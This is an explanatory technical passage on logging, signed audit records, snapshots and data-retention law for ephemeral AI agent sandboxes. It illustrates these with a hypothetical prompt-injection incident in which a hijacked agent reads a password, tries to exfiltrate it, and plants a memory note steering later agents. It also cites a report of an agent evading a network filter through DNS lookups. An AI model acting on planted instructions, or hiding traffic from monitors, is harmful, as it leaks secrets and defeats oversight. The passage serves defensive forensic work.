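The zero-trust principle "assume breach" builds this conflict into the design. It is a reason to delete an instance that nobody suspects, but also a reason to monitor every instance and find out afterwards what an intruder took. If the intruder read a password before 2:17, that password still works after the microVM is deleted, and the shop won't know to change it.

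The shop can satisfy both demands by keeping a record that outlives the instance. But the record then becomes a long-lived store of sensitive data, which ephemeral deployment was supposed to avoid.

### The minimum record

In *Zero-Trust for Agents*, Bouzoukas (2025) proposes saving every request, action, decision and outcome in a log that not even administrators can alter. For one instance, that means eight timestamped items.

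| Item | Entry for the shop's agent | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Instance 4127, started by a payment-server alert | Which instance acted, and why it existed |
| Image digest | Fingerprint of the image it started from | Whether it started from approved code |
| Model version | Exact version and settings | Which model to test later |
| Inputs | Instructions, alert, old notes, log lines | What text could have steered the model |
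| Tool calls | Each command and its result | What the agent did |
| Authorisations | Each token, approval and refusal | What the agent could reach, and who allowed it |
| Outputs | The report and the saved note | What the agent left behind |
| Termination reason | Task finished | Whether the run ended normally |

The harness or a proxy outside the sandbox should write these entries, because an intruder can make programs inside the sandbox report anything. It should also send each entry as soon as the event happens. If the harness sent entries every 30 seconds, an attacker who crashed it could erase up to 30 seconds of evidence.

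### Reconstructing the shop's incident

Suppose the hijacked agent left this record:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | Instance 4127 starts from the approved image and gets a thirty-minute token |
| 2:06 | It reads 200 lines of the server log |
| 2:08 | It reads a configuration file that contains a database password |
| 2:09 | It tries to contact an unknown address, and the network rules block it |
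| 2:11 | It runs a script, which finishes without printing anything |
| 2:14 | It saves a note telling later agents to run the same script before checking a disk |
| 2:16 | It reports the full disk to the engineer on call |
| 2:17 | It finishes, and the control plane revokes the token and deletes the microVM |

Three weeks later, an engineer sees another agent run a script that nobody recognises. The engineer can work backwards:

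1. The memory store identifies the note's author as instance 4127.
2. That instance's inputs include a log line containing instructions, which the agent read two minutes before its first odd action.
3. The web server's log gives the time and network address of the visitor who planted the line.
4. A search of other records finds every agent that read the same line, so the shop can delete the notes they saved.
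5. The configuration file shows which password to change.

None of this requires the microVM, but it leaves some questions unanswered. For example, the script might have unpacked another program, run it and deleted it. The record would contain only the command that started the script, so the engineer couldn't tell what the other program did.

The engineer also can't be sure whether the password left the shop. The connection at 2:09 was blocked, but the agent could have hidden the password in approved traffic, such as a request to the model server. If the record includes the full text of those requests, the engineer can search for the password, though not in every form the agent could have disguised it in. It is safer to assume the attacker has it.

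The visitor's address may belong to a rented or hijacked computer, so it doesn't identify the attacker. The order of events doesn't prove that the planted line caused the agent's behaviour, because the agent had also read 199 other lines and several old notes.

#### Why a replay may differ

An engineer could give the same inputs to the same model and see whether it does the same thing. Bouzoukas includes "deterministic replays", which give the same result every time, among the controls for agents. Such replays are straightforward for most ordinary programs but difficult for a language model.

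A model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, so two runs can differ from the first word. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, but small rounding errors can still change which token that is. These errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is processing, and the engineer can't recreate that load.

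One changed token can change the rest of the run. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a run of 5,000 tokens would have a 61% chance of being identical when repeated.

The outside world changes too. By the time of the replay, the disk is no longer full, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The engineer can supply the recorded tool results instead of running the tools again, but this works only until the model makes a tool call that the original agent never made.

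Repeated tests are more useful than one exact replay. Suppose the model tries to contact the attacker's address in 60 of 100 runs with the planted line and in none of 100 runs without it. That is strong evidence that the line can cause the behaviour and that the behaviour is otherwise rare. Zero in 100 is consistent with a true rate of at most about 3%. These results don't prove what happened at 2:09, but they are good reason for the shop to remove the line and test its defences against it.

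### Signing decisions outside the agent's reach

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the record. *Tracekit Box*, an open-source system from October 2026, runs each job in a microVM with no network card. The microVM can communicate only through channels that a program on the host controls. Commands go in through these channels, and network connections and file changes come out.

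Before allowing anything through, the host program requests a decision from a separate program, the signer, which the agent can't reach from inside the microVM. The signer signs a record of its decision and adds it to a chain in which a hash links each record to the one before. If someone changes or removes a record in the middle, the hashes no longer match.

A connection to an unfamiliar website, for example, goes through these steps:

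1. A program in the microVM asks the host to connect to the site.
2. The host asks the signer, which records whether its policy allows the connection.
3. If the site isn't on the operator's list, the host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
4. The host looks up the site's address and refuses internal addresses, including the one where cloud machines collect their credentials.
5. If every check passes, the host opens the connection.

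For a site already on the list, the host checks the address before asking the signer, and nobody has to approve the connection.

Removing the network card also prevents programs in Tracekit Box's microVM from making DNS lookups, the requests that turn website names into addresses. Network filters can miss these requests. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS lookups, which its network filter did not cover.

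#### Tests of the system

The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware on 26 October. The host refused the credential address, blocked a secret in the wrong part of a request and returned a record that anyone could verify offline. The signer also denied a command that would have shut it down. Each check covers one example of an attack, so passing all 13 doesn't mean the system would stop every variation.

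The developers also sent large numbers of malformed inputs to the parts of the system that read untrusted data, and fixed the nine faults they found. The most serious fault could have sent a real secret to the wrong website while the record listed only the approved one, and every signature would still have been valid.

A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, covering seven commands and 39 connections. The default rules flagged all 39 connections, including some for ordinary package downloads, so an investigator would learn very little from one of those flags.

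#### What the record leaves out

Tracekit Box records what crosses the microVM's boundary, not what happens inside it. If an operator starts a script that runs a hundred commands, the record contains only the command that started the script and whatever the hundred commands sent out of the microVM. On most encrypted connections, only the destination is visible to the host.

For model calls that the host can read, the record includes the destination, result code and size, but not the prompt. The shop's engineer would see that the agent called the model but would not see the planted line. Tracekit Box therefore covers the image digest, authorisations and termination reason well, but the shop would need another log for the model version and full inputs.

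The signatures are only as trustworthy as the signer. In every published run, the signer used the same account as the host program, so another program on that account could have forged records. Giving the signer a separate account would help. So would adding a witness, a second machine that countersigns the record so that nobody can rewrite it later without detection. The current version can't run the signer itself on another machine.

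If the host program crashes, the operator also can't export the record of any microVM that was running. The developers have not yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape, or measured how much the system slows an agent down.

### Taking a snapshot before deletion

A snapshot of the shop's microVM taken just before deletion would capture much of what Tracekit Box misses, including the running programs, the temporary files and anything an intruder had left in memory. Tracekit Box can't take snapshots yet.

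| | Signed record | Snapshot at the end |
|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | Events throughout the run | The whole machine at one moment |
| What it misses | Activity inside the microVM | Programs and files that had already gone |
| How an attacker could defeat it | Hide data in approved traffic | Erase the evidence first, or crash the machine |
| What a thief could get from it | Any text it contains | Passwords, keys and everything in memory |

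A snapshot taken at the shop at 2:17 would probably miss the program that ran at 2:11 and deleted itself. The snapshot might still contain traces of the program in memory that a specialist could recover.

Saving a sandbox causes little delay, as it took about a second in a self-hosted version of E2B. Storage is a bigger problem. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a day, each in a sandbox with half a gibibyte of memory, saving all of that memory takes up to 4.9 tebibytes a day, or almost 900 tebibytes over six months. Compression would reduce this total, but saving the sandboxes' disks as well would add to it.

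The company could save only suspicious instances, but then it would have no snapshot of an intrusion that nobody noticed. It could instead keep every snapshot for a week, which would take about 34 tebibytes. A random sample takes even less space. If the company keeps 1% of snapshots, it has a 1% chance of having a snapshot of any given hijacked agent, but a 63% chance of having at least one if a hundred agents are hijacked.

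Investigators can use forensic checkpointing, which Kubernetes introduced in 2022, to copy a running container, including its memory, without alerting the programs inside. They can then examine the copy on another machine that has no network access or working credentials, in case malware restarts with the copy.

Investigators can preserve a short-lived container, but published measurements of how often the copy explains an attack are hard to find. Researchers could measure this by running the same attacks with signed records, with snapshots and with both, then asking investigators who haven't been told what happened to reconstruct each attack.

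### Keeping logs without keeping everything readable

A log that copies text from every department can leak data between them even when their AI models are well separated. In the Burn-After-Use tests, Zhang and colleagues gave each of three departments its own language model, and no prompt got one department's model to reveal another's data. However, 2 of 20 shared log entries did leak data, because of the logging itself. The sample is small, and the result is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

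#### Redaction

The simplest protection is to remove sensitive text before saving a log entry. This works best for known values, such as the shop's own passwords, but even then mistakes are easy to make. Tracekit Box searches web traffic for several encoded forms of each secret. In its tests, the marker that replaced a secret could combine with nearby text to recreate the secret, and part of a secret could survive when the system read a message in pieces. The developers fixed both faults.

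Names and medical details are harder to find because the system doesn't know them in advance. Redaction can also remove evidence. If the shop replaces every password with "[removed]", an engineer can't tell whether a later request contained the password from the configuration file.

A keyed fingerprint solves this problem. The harness combines the password with a secret key and saves the resulting fingerprint, which is always the same for a given password. If there were no key, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of common passwords and look for a match.

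#### Separate keys

The shop could encrypt the sensitive part of each instance's record with a separate key and leave the times, image digest and termination reason readable for routine monitoring. An engineer investigating instance 4127 would get the key for that record only, and the key service would log the request.

A thief who copied the log store would then get mostly unreadable text, but the key service becomes another valuable target, like the token issuer.

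#### Deletion by destroying keys

Separate keys also make deletion easier. Once the shop destroys the key for instance 4127, every encrypted copy of that text becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups. At 10,000 tasks a day, six months of 32-byte keys would take up only about 59 megabytes.

This can work with signed logs too. If the signer computes its hashes from the encrypted text, the shop can destroy the key without breaking the chain. An auditor can still confirm that a record existed and that nobody has changed it, but can't read it.

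The shop has to destroy every copy of the key, but this doesn't affect text that someone copied before encryption or exported during an investigation.

### What the law says to keep and delete

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The shop's repair agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants could.

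*Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". For a short-lived agent, this presumably means the lifetime of the product, not of each instance, so the records must survive the deletion of any one microVM.

Two other articles cover how long to keep logs. *Article 19*, as reproduced on the data-protection website RGPD, applies to providers, who develop the systems or sell them under their own name. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, applies to deployers, who use the systems. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, say otherwise.

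These duties do not apply yet. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late technical standards as one reason. Only one of the requested standards had come out by October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025), and it covers quality management. Companies therefore have little official guidance on what an agent's log should contain.

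Deleting an instance could also complicate a later investigation. After a serious incident, the European Commission's *Article 73* forbids the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. A routine deletion before anyone knows about the incident probably doesn't break this rule. Engineers who rebuild the affected system after learning of the incident may be more likely to break it. A control plane for high-risk agents should therefore let an operator pause automatic deletion.

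#### Does the AI Act conflict with the GDPR?

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company keep only the personal data it needs for a given purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data deleted in many cases.

The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they seem to. The GDPR allows a company to keep data when EU law requires it, and the AI Act makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data protection law. The AI Act also doesn't require every system to save complete prompts. Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It sets a detailed minimum only for certain biometric systems, which must save information including the time of each use and the input that led to a match.

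An employer could record which version of an agent ranked an applicant, what score it gave and who reviewed the decision. Deciding whether to keep the application itself is harder, because deleting it protects the applicant's privacy, but the applicant may later need it to show that the agent discriminated against them.

#### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In a copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers asked a New York court to make the company preserve ChatGPT's output logs. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, but OpenAI's later responses did not say whether it would.

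On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider because the order conflicted with its legal and contractual commitments, but she denied the request. In its formal objection in June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

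OpenAI's duty to save new data lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts connected to a list of websites.

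If a person in the United States deleted a chat in June 2025, a copy could therefore still have been preserved for the lawsuit months later. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their material.

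Encrypting logs with short-lived keys wouldn't avoid such an order, because the court could require the company to keep the keys. A company that never creates a log is in a stronger position, but it isn't always safe from an order. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), an American court ordered a file-sharing website to start preserving data that had existed only in its server's working memory.

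### Misuse spread over many sessions

The amount of data an operator keeps also limits which attacks it can detect. Suppose another of the shop's agents answers customer questions and may read up to five customer records per session. An attacker who hijacks 2,000 sessions can read 10,000 records without exceeding the limit in any of them. A monitor that checks each session separately would not raise an alarm.

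The same is true when a person splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. Suppose a project needs answers to five questions, and one customer in 50 asks each of them in a given month. Each question is too common to be suspicious. If customers chose their questions independently, only one in about 310 million would ask all five that month. In reality, people often ask related questions, so a chemistry student might ask several of the five for a good reason. The combination would still be much more informative than any single question.

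To detect it, the operator needs to keep:

- a way to link sessions, such as an account or payment method
- enough information about each session to recognise its part in the larger project
- both of these for at least as long as the project takes

If the attacker asks six questions a week apart, the questions span 35 days, so a log that goes back only 30 days never contains all six. If the attacker spreads the work over several accounts, as the intruder in the 16-day AWS attack did, the operator needs other data to link the accounts, such as network addresses, and that data also reveals more about ordinary customers.

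#### The case for keeping less

Stored histories that help catch attackers also contain other users' questions, which may be about an illness, a divorce or a problem at work. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers. A detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users will flag about ten attackers and 1,000 innocent people. If someone reads every flagged history, they will read the conversations of about 100 innocent people for each attacker.

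The operator can keep less data and still detect some incidents. The shop doesn't need the contents of customer records to count how many its agents have read. It could keep daily totals for each agent type, data source and destination, and save the full text only when a total looks unusual. However, investigators can learn from the totals only what someone chose to count in advance. If the shop never recorded which agents read a particular log line, it can't find those agents later.

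Linking sessions doesn't require permanent account names either. The shop could replace each account name with a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(monthly secret key, account name)

Here H is a keyed hash function. The same account gets the same pseudonym all month, so the monitor can connect that account's sessions. Once the shop destroys the key at the end of the month, nobody can calculate the pseudonym from the account name. But an attack that continues into the next month appears under a new pseudonym, and the remaining details may still identify someone. Bouzoukas lists linking log metadata as a risk that remains even with the proposed controls.

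How much data to keep should depend on what the agent does. The shop's repair agents act on the shop's own servers, so keeping six months of command and file-access logs reveals fairly little about customers and could help explain a serious break-in. A public chatbot receives far more personal information, which strengthens the case for deleting conversations quickly. Services like Apple's Private Cloud Compute delete each request after answering it, so their operators can't search past prompts for a harmful project spread over several weeks.
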